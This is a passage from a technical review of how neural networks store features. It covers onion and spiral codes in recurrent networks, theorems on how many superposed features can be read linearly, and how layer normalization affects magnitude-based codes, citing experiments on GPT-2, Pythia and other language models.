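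The researchers also gave the network five features of differing importance to remember at once. According to the summary in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a two-entry network kept all five features when it had to output them immediately, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and only one with a delay of three or more. Holding a feature for only part of the delay is useless, so the network completely drops any feature it cannot hold throughout. Here too, the network lost information when it ran short of space, rather than using a code based on size.

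Shi and colleagues report that only about 8 to 54 per cent of the trained networks, depending on the experiment, showed the arrangements that Sharma and colleagues analysed. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in the best networks with 100 entries and 75 features, but only for a delay of two steps. Their theory also assumes that inputs at different times are independent, which is not true of language.

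*RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) describes recurrent networks that combine two methods on a different memory task. One is to store several items in separate subspaces and rotate each towards a fixed readout when it is needed. The other is to stretch and bend the whole arrangement so that the needed item stands out.

### Unused width

The widest networks of Csordás and colleagues learned separate directions on their own, but not every recurrent network does this when it is wide enough. In *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dobson and Ragni (2026) measured how many independent directions of change in the inputs still have a noticeable effect on the hidden state. This number cannot exceed the network's width, and in ordinary recurrent networks without gates it stopped growing well below that limit. The networks had hidden states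 with 200 entries and read 100 inputs. In an untrained ordinary network, the final state depended mainly on the few most recent inputs.

Dobson and Ragni then built a network with a separate block of eight entries for every time step. Each new input enters the top block, and everything already stored moves down by one block. They tested it on a copying task, in which the network reads ten tokens and must output them after a gap of 100 or 250 steps. The network with separate blocks learned the task. An ordinary network of the same width became unstable during training, and a network whose recurrent matrix preserves vector lengths didn't learn the task reliably with the shorter gap and did no better than guessing with the longer one. A wide state therefore doesn't guarantee separate storage. The wide networks of Csordás and colleagues probably store items separately because their gates can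 shut some entries completely while others stay open, but Dobson and Ragni left the effect of gates for later work.

Their measure also shows why "space" means something different for tokens than for continuous values. The toy model in the previous section had three entries, so its state could reflect at most three independent changes. It could still store any of the 27 sequences of three tokens, because it only had to tell 27 cases apart and could do so by placing them at different points along the same directions.

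### A network trained on English words

Csordás and colleagues trained their networks on random tokens, where any token can follow any other. Momeni and colleagues studied an LSTM trained to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words, with common words appearing more often than rare ones. Each of its two state vectors had 128 entries. Its builders had chosen the smallest size that allowed it to repeat all the training words perfectly, so it was probably close to its capacity, like the narrow networks in the repeat task.

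Momeni and colleagues compared their spiral, in which a sound's contribution shrinks and turns, with separate subspaces and with the onion formula. The table shows the percentage of edits to one sound that produced exactly the intended word.

| Kind of edit | Real word to made-up word | Made-up word to real word |
|---|---|---|
| Separate subspace for each position | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Separate subspace for each pair of positions | 17.3 | 22.7 |
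| Onion | 63.1 | 90.1 |
| Spiral | 72.3 | 92.7 |

The subspace edits did far worse than either of the others, so this network does not store positions in separate subspaces. The spiral and onion formulas performed about equally for the first few sounds, but the onion formula's success rate fell sharply from the fourth. This would be expected if the network stores later sounds at magnitudes so small that magnitude alone hardly separates them. When Momeni and colleagues edited one real word into another, both formulas succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time.

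The spiral is also close to the best that this kind of edit can do. With a separate scaling vector learned for each position, and no formula connecting the positions, accuracy was 77 per cent, compared with 73 for the spiral and 65 for the onion formula under the same conditions. The network learned the shrinking, since in untrained networks of the same design every sound contributed about equally whatever its position.

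English allows only some combinations of sounds, and the edits worked less well on words with unfamiliar combinations. With the spiral formula, accuracy on made-up words rose from 72 to 77 per cent when Momeni and colleagues left out words containing a pair of neighbouring sounds that never occurred in training, and to 87 per cent when they left out words containing a run of three that never occurred. They conclude that the statistics of the language shape the code. The unedited network could repeat every word in the test, so the decoder can produce even the unusual ones. The problem is probably the edit itself, which accounts for a sound and its position but not its neighbours. If the network stores a sound somewhat differently depending on its neighbours, the edit will fail most often where the neighbours are unusual.

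It is hard to say how much of the spiral comes from the training data. The network differs from those of Csordás and colleagues in design and width as well as in what it was trained on, and all the results come from one trained copy. To isolate the effect of the data, someone would have to train the same network separately on English words and on random sequences of the same sounds.

Momeni and colleagues also looked for the pattern in recordings from the auditory cortex of people listening to spoken sentences. The change in the brain's response from one speech sound to the next got smaller later in a word, even among sounds that were about equally predictable. These data are correlational, so they do not show that the brain uses size to keep track of position, and each sound was repeated too few times to test for rotation.

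The rotation may connect the different results on width. If a token's representation does not turn between positions, it is an onion representation. If it turns by 90 degrees each time, always into dimensions that no earlier position has used, every position has its own directions. A spiral lies between these two cases. Momeni and colleagues propose training larger versions of their network to see whether the angle between positions grows towards 90 degrees as more dimensions become available.

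## How many features fit in a vector when they must be read linearly

The widest recurrent networks in the repeat task had enough dimensions to give every position its own directions. A large language model has too many features for this. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, notes that researchers have extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, while language models typically have between 768 and 8,192 dimensions. Most of the features must therefore overlap. Whether this pushes a model towards nonlinear storage depends on how many overlapping features its later layers can still read linearly.

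### How interference adds up

Suppose feature j has the direction a_j and the value z_j, so that the activation vector f is the sum of z_j a_j over all features. If the probe for feature i has the vector b_i, its reading is

b_i · f = z_i (b_i · a_i) + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (b_i · a_j)

The first term is the signal, which equals z_i when b_i · a_i is 1. The second term is interference from the other features. Each contributes its value times the dot product of its direction with the probe, which can raise or lower the reading. A feature with a value of zero contributes nothing, so only active features interfere.

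Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in two dimensions, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. The probe for each feature is that feature's direction, and the dot product of any two different directions is −0.5.

| Active features | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

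A cutoff of 0.25 correctly identifies whether each feature is active as long as no more than two are. When all three are active, they cancel out and leave the same vector as when none are, so no reader of any kind can distinguish the two cases.

The "cat" and "happy" features showed that directions can overlap without interfering. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case. They start with nearly perpendicular vectors, then add one large vector to every feature direction and a different large vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe. The feature directions then all point almost the same way, but the probes still work because they are nearly perpendicular to the large vector that the feature directions share.

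No choice of probes can rescue an onion representation in this way, because a token keeps the same direction at every position.

### What the theorems require

Garg and colleagues asked how wide an activation vector must be to hold m features when up to k of them can be active at once. They require every reading to be within a small error ε of the true value for every possible combination of k active features. The widths below omit constant factors, which depend on ε for linear reading.

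| Kind of reading | Width |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, sufficient | k · log(m/k) |
| Linear, sufficient | k² · log m |
| Linear, necessary | (k² / log k) · log(m/k) |

The nonlinear result is older and comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal with few nonzero values from a small number of measurements. Among all lists of feature values that would produce the activation vector, the reader picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With suitable feature directions, this is exactly the true list. A rough argument explains the width of about k · log(m/k). The number of ways to choose k active features out of m has a logarithm of about this size, so if each entry of the vector can hold only a fixed amount of information, it takes about this many entries just to specify which features are active.

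Garg and colleagues show that random directions are good enough for linear reading. They set each entry of each direction to +1/√d or −1/√d at random and use the same vectors as probes. The dot product of two such vectors is an average of d random signs, so it is typically about 1/√d in size, and much larger values are exponentially rare. A width of about log m / μ² is therefore enough to keep the overlap of every pair below a limit μ. With k active features, the interference is then at most kμ. Setting μ = ε/k limits this to ε and gives a width of about k² · log m / ε².

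The lower bound must hold for any arrangement, including those where the probes differ from the feature directions. The proof puts the dot products of all probes with all directions into an m-by-m table, whose diagonal entries must be close to 1. Because the vectors have only d entries, the table has at most d independent rows. But a theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have many independent rows. So if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair with an interference above ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, then implies that some probe has this much interference from at least 2k features. At least k of these shift the reading in the same direction, so an input with only k of those features active produces an error above ε.

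Adding a bias and an increasing activation function to the linear readout barely helps. Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower bound holds when the readout only has to put each feature on the correct side of a cutoff. A network needs further steps of computation, as in peeling, to get past the bound.

Compressed sensing has a version of peeling called orthogonal matching pursuit. But the nonlinear theorem in the table does not cover onion representations, because it needs features with distinguishable directions. For example, the earlier two-letter code stores "ab" as (1, 0.4). The true features are "first letter a" and "second letter b", each with a value of 1, for a total of 2. The reader in the theorem would instead return "first letter a" at 1 and "first letter b" at 0.4, because those values add up to only 1.4. Peeling gets the right answer because it uses the fact that each position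 holds one letter at a known size. The theorem therefore shows that nonlinear reading can save space, but it gives no particular reason to mark position by size.

### Two worked cases

The next table applies the three expressions to the repeat task, which has 9 active features out of 270, and to an activation vector with 4,096 entries and a million features. It uses natural logarithms and sets all constants to one, so only the order of the figures is meaningful.

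| Kind of reading | Repeat task: width | 4,096 entries, a million features: number active |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, sufficient | 31 | 545 |
| Linear, sufficient | 453 | 17 |
| Linear, necessary | 125 | 38 |

The recurrent networks that learned onion representations had 48 or 64 entries, both between 31 and 125. This is loosely consistent with the explanation of Csordás and colleagues that the networks were too narrow to store the tokens linearly. The match is only loose because the theorems cover every combination of nine features, including nine different tokens all in first place, which never occurs in the task. A code for real sequences can be much narrower, as the nine circles and the 64-entry networks without feedback in the previous section show. The task also could not require 453 dimensions, since 270 are enough to put all the features at right angles.

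In the larger case, the vector can hold 17 active features if they are read linearly and 545 if they are read nonlinearly. The lower bound rules out linear reading for more than 38. The real constants would change these figures a great deal. With the constants from the proof by Garg and colleagues and an allowed error of 0.5, linear reading is guaranteed to work for only four active features.

The width needed for linear reading depends far more on how many features are active at once than on how many exist. At a fixed width, increasing the total from a million features to a billion lowers the number that can be active together only from 17 to 14, whereas doubling the number active from 17 to 34 requires four times the width. A wide activation vector can therefore hold an enormous number of linearly readable features, as long as few are active together. Nonlinear reading has a greater advantage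 when many are active at once.

### Why typical interference is milder

The bounds for linear reading assume the worst case, in which the interference from all k active features has the same sign. Usually some of it is positive and some negative, so it partly cancels. If the feature directions are random, each active feature contributes about 1/√d, and the total is typically about √(k/d) rather than k/√d. With 100 active features and 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.16 instead of 1.56.

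Vompa (2026) proved this in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*. For any fixed set of k active features, random directions allow accurate linear reading with high probability at a width of about k · log m. The required width grows with k instead of k², much as it does for nonlinear reading. In the larger case above, with an allowed error of 0.5, no added noise and a 1 per cent chance of failure, Vompa's formula allows 26 active features, compared with four in the worst case. In Vompa's simulations of linear reading, with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, a closer estimate that treats interference as normally distributed matched the failure rates well when failures were rare.

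Even mild interference can cause many errors when there are a million features to read. With 100 active features and 4,096 dimensions, an absent feature reads above 0.5 only about once in 1,500 cases, but checking all million features would still give roughly 700 false positives. This error rate is tolerable for a layer that needs only a few particular features, but not for one that has to recover the complete list.

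An activation function is also more useful in the typical case. Shi and colleagues describe a code that stores two features in one number by subtracting the second from the first. If each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other, a reader with a ReLU makes errors only when both are active, or once in 10,000 inputs. This reader accounts for 99 per cent of the variation in each feature, while the best purely linear reader accounts for half.

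Real features are not independent, which can help or hurt. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that interference can be constructive when features tend to occur together. In Vompa's example, if "Christmas" and "December" have similar directions, each raises the reading of the other, which is usually correct. The same overlap is misleading in a text about Christmas in July. The repeat task has no such regularities because its tokens are random, and neither would any other arbitrary list that a model had to store exactly.

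### Whether large models are short of space

Csordás and colleagues argue that large models may be under pressure to compress because they have so many features for their width. The theorems weaken this argument, because the required width grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The argument would be stronger if it were based on the number of features active at once, k, instead of the total number, m. In the repeat task, k² · log m is about seven times the width of the 64-entry networks. A model with 4,096 dimensions and a million features would reach the same ratio with about 46 active features. It is hard to tell whether real models have more than that. As Shi and colleagues point out, the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so any count of active features depends on the method used to estimate them.

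If many features are active, a transformer might be able to read them nonlinearly. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can decode nonlinearly, step by step, and concludes that language models could hold features more densely than linear readers can detect. Vompa also found that subtracting the strongest features first works well on language-model activations, where a few features are much stronger than the rest. This method resembles peeling, but each feature still has its own direction, and its size indicates how strongly it is present. The result is a reason to look for nonlinear reading in large models, but only weak evidence for onion representations.

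A model may also run out of capacity to compute features before it runs out of space to store them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit about networks that compute many combinations of the form "feature i and feature j are both active". A network with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision that can handle any task in a certain family can compute at most about d²/log d new features, though it could store exponentially many. A shortage of computing capacity would count against peeling, which saves space but requires extra computation.

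### Measurements on trained language models

Guha estimated how many nearly perpendicular directions a language model has room for. To estimate how much overlap the model tolerates, Guha scaled its token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before the first block) to length one, calculated the dot product of every pair, and took the mean plus two standard deviations. Guha then trained sets of artificial vectors to spread out as far as possible and fitted a formula for how many fit at a given overlap. For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions and an estimated tolerance of 0.0645, the formula gives about 40 million directions.

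This is an estimate of available room, as Guha stresses, and the model may use far less. It is also very rough. A simpler formula in the same paper fits the artificial vectors almost as well but gives about two billion directions for the same model. Even if 40 million directions fit, a layer may not be able to read many of them together. With an overlap of 0.0645 between every pair, eight active features could produce an interference of 0.52, so a cutoff of 0.5 is guaranteed to separate active from inactive features only when seven or fewer are active.

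Among models with small overlaps, the wider ones tended to have the smallest. Guha suggests that larger models may give up some capacity to make reading more reliable, but leaves other explanations open. Random directions would produce part of this trend anyway, because their typical overlap also shrinks with width, as 1/√d. In a second group of mostly narrower models, the average overlap was well above zero, typically 0.1 to 0.9. Guha takes this as evidence that these models do not use superposition in their embeddings. But the embeddings may instead share a common component, which probes can ignore, as the construction by Garg and colleagues shows.

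*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examines the output matrix, which turns the final activation vector into a score for each token, and treats each token's row as a feature direction. In four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the activation vector. This is close to the smallest average possible when there are many more directions than dimensions, so the rows are well spread out. Random directions also come close to this minimum, so the result doesn't show that training spread the rows out.

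Liu and colleagues also trained a toy network that stores features in superposition. Its loss, the error measure that training reduces, was roughly proportional to the number of active features and inversely proportional to width. Both results fit the estimate above, since squared interference is typically about k/d. In the language models, the part of the loss that depends on width fell as 1/d^0.91, so doubling the width would remove nearly half of it.

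If interference is the cause, it still reduces large models' accuracy somewhat, and they would benefit from storing features more efficiently. That would support a modest version of the argument by Csordás and colleagues. However, Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements cover only the output matrix and do not establish why the loss falls. The toy network could not have learned an onion representation, because it is designed only to store features linearly and read them in one step.

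Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured superposition inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions, and calculated each direction's share p_i of the total activity. The number of "effective features" is

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Eight equally active features give F = 8, and uneven activity gives a lower number. Dividing F by the number of neurons measures how crowded a layer is. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, crowding was highest in the early multilayer perceptrons and declined in later ones, so the need to fit many features into few neurons probably varies between layers. Small networks that Bereska and colleagues trained on algorithmic tasks had no more effective features than neurons, probably because too many inputs were active at once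 for superposition to work. The measure relies on the autoencoder to separate the features, so it would tend to miss items that share a direction and differ only in magnitude.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) traced how interference affects the output of a transformer with one layer, 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They calculated how strongly each token, position and learned feature acts on the others and on the output through the residual stream. In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only make predictions worse, but the model still predicts "E" because other connections outweigh it.

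Harmful connections did little damage overall. When Turner and colleagues removed the 70 per cent of connections that affected the output least, the loss rose by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. In every group, the most influential helpful connection had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. The model had therefore learned to tolerate interference, so a nonlinear code would help it less. Its vocabulary was also more crowded than Llama 2 7B's, with 16 tokens per dimension compared with about eight.

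## What layer normalization removes and what it keeps

An onion representation encodes position by magnitude. Transformers use layer normalization to rescale each activation vector before it enters a block, which removes the vector's overall length from the block's input. The rescaling preserves the relative magnitudes that an onion representation depends on, but it makes peeling harder.

### What the formulas do to size

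*Layer Normalization* (2016) introduced the original version. For an activation vector x with d entries, let μ be the average of the entries and σ their standard deviation. The output is

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here γ and β are lists of learned numbers, one per entry, which are the same for every input. RMSNorm, from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), leaves out μ and β:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/rms(x)

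The term rms(x) is the square root of the average squared entry, which equals the length of x divided by √d.

Multiplying x by a positive number c also multiplies μ, σ and rms(x) by c. The factor cancels, so x and cx produce the same output. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only for vectors close to zero.) *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes the outputs as points on a fixed ellipsoid, whose shape for RMSNorm depends only on γ.

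In the usual design, called pre-norm, a block takes the normalized vector as input but adds its output to the original vector, so x becomes x + F(Norm(x)). The residual stream therefore has a length, but normalization removes it from the next block's input. If a model used a total-norm code, such as doubling the length of the stream to mark a question, the next block would receive the same input for questions and statements.

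Relative sizes stay the same, as they did in the two-letter code. If a and b have length 1 and are at right angles, dividing a + 0.4b by its length gives 0.928a + 0.371b. RMSNorm also multiplies both terms by √d and γ, so their ratio doesn't change.

Subtracting the mean removes one direction, in which all entries are equal. This hardly matters in a vector with thousands of entries, but it would ruin the two-letter code from the first section. That code stores "aa" as (1.4, 0) and "ab" as (1, 0.4). Layer normalization turns both into (1, −1) before applying γ and β, while RMSNorm would keep them distinct.

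A block can therefore still read the top layer of an onion representation. In the toy model with a factor of 0.4, after division by length, the first token has a coefficient of at least 0.83 and any other token has at most 0.55, so a cutoff of 0.7 separates them. A real residual stream also holds other features, which lower all of these coefficients. A block would then have to compare the tokens' coefficients instead of using a fixed cutoff.

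Normalization can also do some of the decoding. Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, showed that normalization after a linear step can stretch and fold a set of points. They trained a small network with normalization as its only nonlinear step, and it learned to separate two interlocking spirals. In the simpler case of the two-letter code, the two entries add up to 1.4 for all four sequences before normalization. After division by length, they add up to 1 for aa and bb and to 1.3 for ab and ba, so a linear probe can now detect whether the letters match. It still can't recover the second letter, because that letter alternates along the circle as it did along the line.

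### Why peeling is harder

To peel off the top token, a block has to subtract that token's vector at the right scale. It should subtract a from a + 0.4b and 2a from 2a + 0.8b. But normalization gives the block the same input in both cases, so it produces the same output. If that output is −a, the first sum becomes 0.4b, as intended, but the second becomes a + 0.8b, which still contains the top token.

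| Residual stream | After adding −a | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| a + 0.4b | 0.4b | The next block correctly reads b |
| 2a + 0.8b | a + 0.8b | The next block reads a again |
| 0.5a + 0.2b | −0.5a + 0.2b | The next block reads b, but a later a would be lost |

This is a problem only if the overall scale varies. If a model always writes the first token at size 1, a block only has to identify the token and subtract it at that size. Fixed sizes are harder to maintain when an attention block copies the tokens from another position, because attention also reads normalized vectors, so the size of the copy depends on what else was in the original vector.

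A large, fixed reference direction would solve the problem. Let r be a direction perpendicular to a and b, and suppose the residual stream always contains 10r. The next table gives the coefficients after division by length.

| Residual stream | r | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + 0.4b | 0 | 0.928 | 0.371 |
| 2a + 0.8b | 0 | 0.928 | 0.371 |
| 10r + a + 0.4b | 0.994 | 0.099 | 0.040 |
| 10r + 2a + 0.8b | 0.978 | 0.196 | 0.078 |

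With the reference, doubling the code nearly doubles the coefficients of a and b, so the block can compute how much to subtract. The reference r has to stay fixed, because if it doubled too, the factor would cancel again.

A block can also create a reference. Suppose it adds r at size 1 regardless of the stream's length. A stream of a becomes a + r, and a stream of 2a becomes 2a + r. After division by length, the coefficient of r is 0.71 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, so the next block can distinguish them. In principle, then, a total-norm code is unreadable only to the first block that receives it.

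### Whether normalization favours directions

A network with ReLU activations divides the space of activation vectors into flat-sided regions, called polytopes, and computes a different linear function in each. Some interpretability researchers have proposed explaining networks in terms of these regions as well as directions. One objection is that layer normalization rescales vectors by a factor that depends on every feature in the residual stream, so the factor is hard to control. If rescaling can move a vector out of the region that gives it its meaning, training should favour storing information in directions, which rescaling doesn't change.

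Defenders of the polytope view replied that directions and regions can both carry meaning. If every boundary passes through the origin, rescaling a vector never moves it across one. They agreed that normalization could create a preference for directions but had not measured its strength.

An onion representation uses regions that rescaling does not affect. In the two-letter code, "a comes first" means that the coefficient of a is larger than that of b, which remains true at any scale. Normalization favors storing information in the direction of the whole activation vector, but it does not require each feature to have its own direction. The argument from normalization therefore counts against total-norm codes but has little bearing on onion representations.

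Normalization may not be the main reason that direction matters. In informal experiments, toy transformers without normalization behaved much the same way. One proposed explanation is that the model scores each possible next token by a dot product, so training rewards aligning the final vector with the correct token's direction. Length still matters in such a model, because doubling the final vector doubles every score, which gives the top-scoring token a higher probability.

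### Large reference directions in trained networks

Some GPT-2 models may have the kind of reference described above, a direction with a very large magnitude that carries some information about scale through normalization. A similar idea was proposed earlier for StyleGAN, an image generator whose pictures often contained blobs resembling water droplets. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) traced the blobs to a step that normalizes each feature map, the grid of values that records one visual feature across the image. It proposed that a strong local spike dominates the statistics used for normalization, which lets the network control the strength of the signal everywhere else. When the researchers removed the normalization step, the droplets disappeared.

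*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about language models. In Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3, a few fixed entries of the residual stream are much larger than the others for most tokens, whatever the text.

The learned weights suggest that these entries mainly serve to shrink the others. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters that Qiu and colleagues trained, entry 304 was persistently large. Most values of γ were close to 1, but the value for entry 304 fell as low as 0.004. The blocks therefore receive very little of the entry itself, although it still increases rms(x) and so shrinks everything else. In the example with 10r, a γ this small would remove r and leave a block with about 0.10a + 0.04b in one case and 0.20a + 0.08b in the other.

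Qiu and colleagues tested whether models need this rescaling by training variants of a 2-billion-parameter model. When they replaced normalization with a function that treats each entry separately, the largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 73, but the loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216. They could train this variant only at a lower learning rate. In a model with a gate that already controlled the strength of the attention output, capping all activations at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Adding another gate after each normalization step, so that the model could rescale directly, reduced the largest activation from about 2,800 to 430 and slightly lowered the loss.

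These experiments show that models benefit from rescaling and use large entries to do it. They do not show whether models also use these entries as a fixed reference for measuring length. A large entry that stays constant preserves information about the size of the rest of the vector, while one that varies changes how strongly the rest of the vector affects the next block. Qiu and colleagues did not investigate why rescaling helps.

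Large entries can also have a role in training. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, studied extreme values that appear mainly at one token, usually the first. Many later tokens attend to this token, so it accumulates large gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights. Normalization divides the gradient passing back through a vector by roughly rms(x), so a large vector keeps the gradient small. When they removed individual large entries, the gradient multiplied by rms(x) stayed nearly constant, as this account predicts. The effect depended on the combined size of the entries, and a different random seed produced different large entries. A large entry alone is therefore not evidence that a model is storing scale information.

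### Neurons that set confidence

One group of neurons clearly acts through the normalization scale. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the last multilayer perceptron that have large output weights but barely affect any token's score directly. These neurons write to directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions among its 768 dimensions.

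These neurons make the final vector longer, and the final normalization then shrinks the part that determines the scores. Suppose the final vector is 4a + 2b, where a and b are the directions of two candidate words. Normalization divides this vector by its length, and each word's score is ten times its coefficient in the result. Let r be a direction that the output matrix maps to zero.

| Final vector | Score for a | Score for b | Probability of a |
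|---|---|---|---|
| 4a + 2b | 8.9 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 4a + 2b + 8r | 4.4 | 2.2 | 90% |

The model still prefers a but is less confident. To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activation and measured the change in loss, first letting the normalization scale change as usual and then holding it constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for six confidence neurons, in some cases removing most of the effect on loss. The researchers found confidence neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

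In a case study of a model repeating a sequence from earlier in the text, the neurons made the model less confident in its prediction, which limits the loss when that prediction is wrong.

This is direct evidence that trained transformers use normalization to convey a magnitude. But the neurons rescale all the scores together, so they set only one magnitude per prediction. An onion representation would have to store several tokens at different magnitudes and then separate them.

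### Growing streams and the weight of later additions

The length of the residual stream also changes from layer to layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, it grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. The attention weights grow at about the same rate, which suggests that training built the growth into the model. The first token follows a different pattern, and in some other models the stream gets shorter across some layers.

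One proposed reason, still a guess, is that a transformer can overshadow old information more easily than it can cancel it. To cancel a feature, a block must add its exact opposite, but the block receives only the normalized stream, which doesn't include the feature's actual size. Writing new information at a larger size avoids this problem. At 4.5 per cent growth per layer, a feature that no block touches loses half of its share of the stream in about 16 layers.

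The growth makes the size of a contribution depend on which layer wrote it. This resembles an onion representation, but the growth is too slow for peeling. The toy model makes each token 2.5 times as large as the next. GPT-2 XL would take about 21 layers to grow by that factor, so only two or three such steps fit in the whole network. Different layers can also write in different directions, and then size isn't needed to tell their contributions apart.

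*The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator* (2026) notes that an update of a given size rotates a longer stream less. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length 10 turns it by 5.7 degrees, but the same addition turns a stream of length 20 by only 2.9 degrees. Doubling the stream leaves the next block's input and output unchanged but halves the weight of that output relative to the existing stream, so later blocks receive a different mixture.

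This gives a simple explanation for why Aparin and Gaintseva's probes found almost no information about concepts in the stream's length. They also steered models by turning the stream towards a concept's direction three quarters of the way through the layers. When they turned it strongly, also lengthening it by 20 per cent kept the models' language predictions more accurate, with little effect on the concept itself. They suggest that a longer vector leaves more capacity for other information. But lengthening multiplies every feature equally, so after normalization the next block receives the same input as it would without the lengthening. The benefit must come from giving later blocks' additions less weight.

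### Rotating and rescaling the stream

Vardhan and Teja compared the importance of direction and length by disturbing each by the same distance. To move an activation vector h by a distance δ, they either multiplied it by 1 + δ/‖h‖ or 1 − δ/‖h‖, chosen at random, or rotated it in a random direction by the angle

θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

For a vector of length 20 and a distance of 5, this means multiplying it by 0.75 or 1.25, or rotating it by about 14 degrees. They did this to every token in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and vectors typically 15 to 25 long.

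At a distance of 1, rotation raised the loss by 0.368 and rescaling raised it by 0.009, a ratio of 42.9 when calculated from the unrounded figures. The ratio fell at larger distances, probably because a model that already predicts very badly can't get much worse. Vardhan and Teja also used 200 pairs of sentences to test whether the model chose verbs that agree with their subjects. The undisturbed model did so 89.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

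| Distance | Loss increase, rotation | Loss increase, rescaling | Agreement accuracy, rotation | Agreement accuracy, rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 88% | 69% |
| 10 | 7.1 | 3.3 | 77% | 56% |
| 15 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 67% | 54% |

Rescaling therefore harmed general prediction less but agreement more. Vardhan and Teja suggest that length carries information about how deep a word lies in the grammatical structure of its sentence. But the correlation between length and depth is only 0.14, so one accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in the other. An explanation at least as plausible is that rescaling at eight successive layers changes the relative weight of what earlier and later layers add, and agreement may depend on that balance.

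In an experiment that fits this explanation, Vardhan and Teja replaced the normalized vectors in the disturbed layers with those saved from an undisturbed run. This undid 30 per cent of the loss increase from rescaling and 14 per cent of the increase from rotation. The replacement gives the blocks in those layers their correct inputs, but the stream is still rescaled, so later layers receive the wrong mixture. Replacing the attention outputs instead undid 15 per cent of the loss increase from rescaling and 28 per cent of the increase from rotation.

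The results vary between models. In Pythia-1.4B, rotation did 57 times as much damage as rescaling at a distance of 2, compared with 23 times in the smaller model. Rotation also did far more damage in OPT-1.3B, but repairing attention helped more with rescaling. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, small rescalings did about five times as much damage as rotations. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization is responsible. But layer normalization and RMSNorm are equally insensitive to the length of their input, so the formulas alone do not explain the reversal, and TinyLlama also differs from Pythia in other ways.

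Other models with RMSNorm do not show this reversal in a related test. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) studied ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and GPT-OSS families. Guda set aside the few dimensions most closely tied to the next prediction and disturbed the rest, which make up nearly all of the stream. Scrambling the direction of this remainder changed the predicted probabilities about 60 times as much as halving its length.

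Guda did not match the distances. Scrambling typically moves a vector by 1.4 times its length and halving moves it by half its length, so scrambling moves it 2.8 times as far. Even if the effect grew with the square of the distance, this would explain only about an eightfold difference in effect. Direction therefore seems to matter more in these models as well.

None of these experiments tests for an onion representation. Rescaling a whole vector keeps the ratios between its parts, but rotating it in a random direction can change them. An onion representation would therefore be more sensitive to rotation than to rescaling, as would a code that gives every feature its own direction.

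### Removing normalization after training

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed normalization from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced σ, which depends on the input, with a fixed average, which made the whole step linear. Doing this everywhere at once broke the models, so the researchers replaced one normalization step at a time and trained the model briefly after each replacement. They also added a penalty for differences in standard deviation between tokens.

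The table compares the loss of these models with the loss of models that received the same amount of extra training but kept normalization. The text comes from OpenWebText, the dataset used for the extra training.

| Model | Loss with normalization | Loss without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 |

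The differences are small, but further training didn't close them. GPT-2 XL without normalization also failed badly on a few sequences from another dataset, The Pile. Its average loss there was 130, but its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

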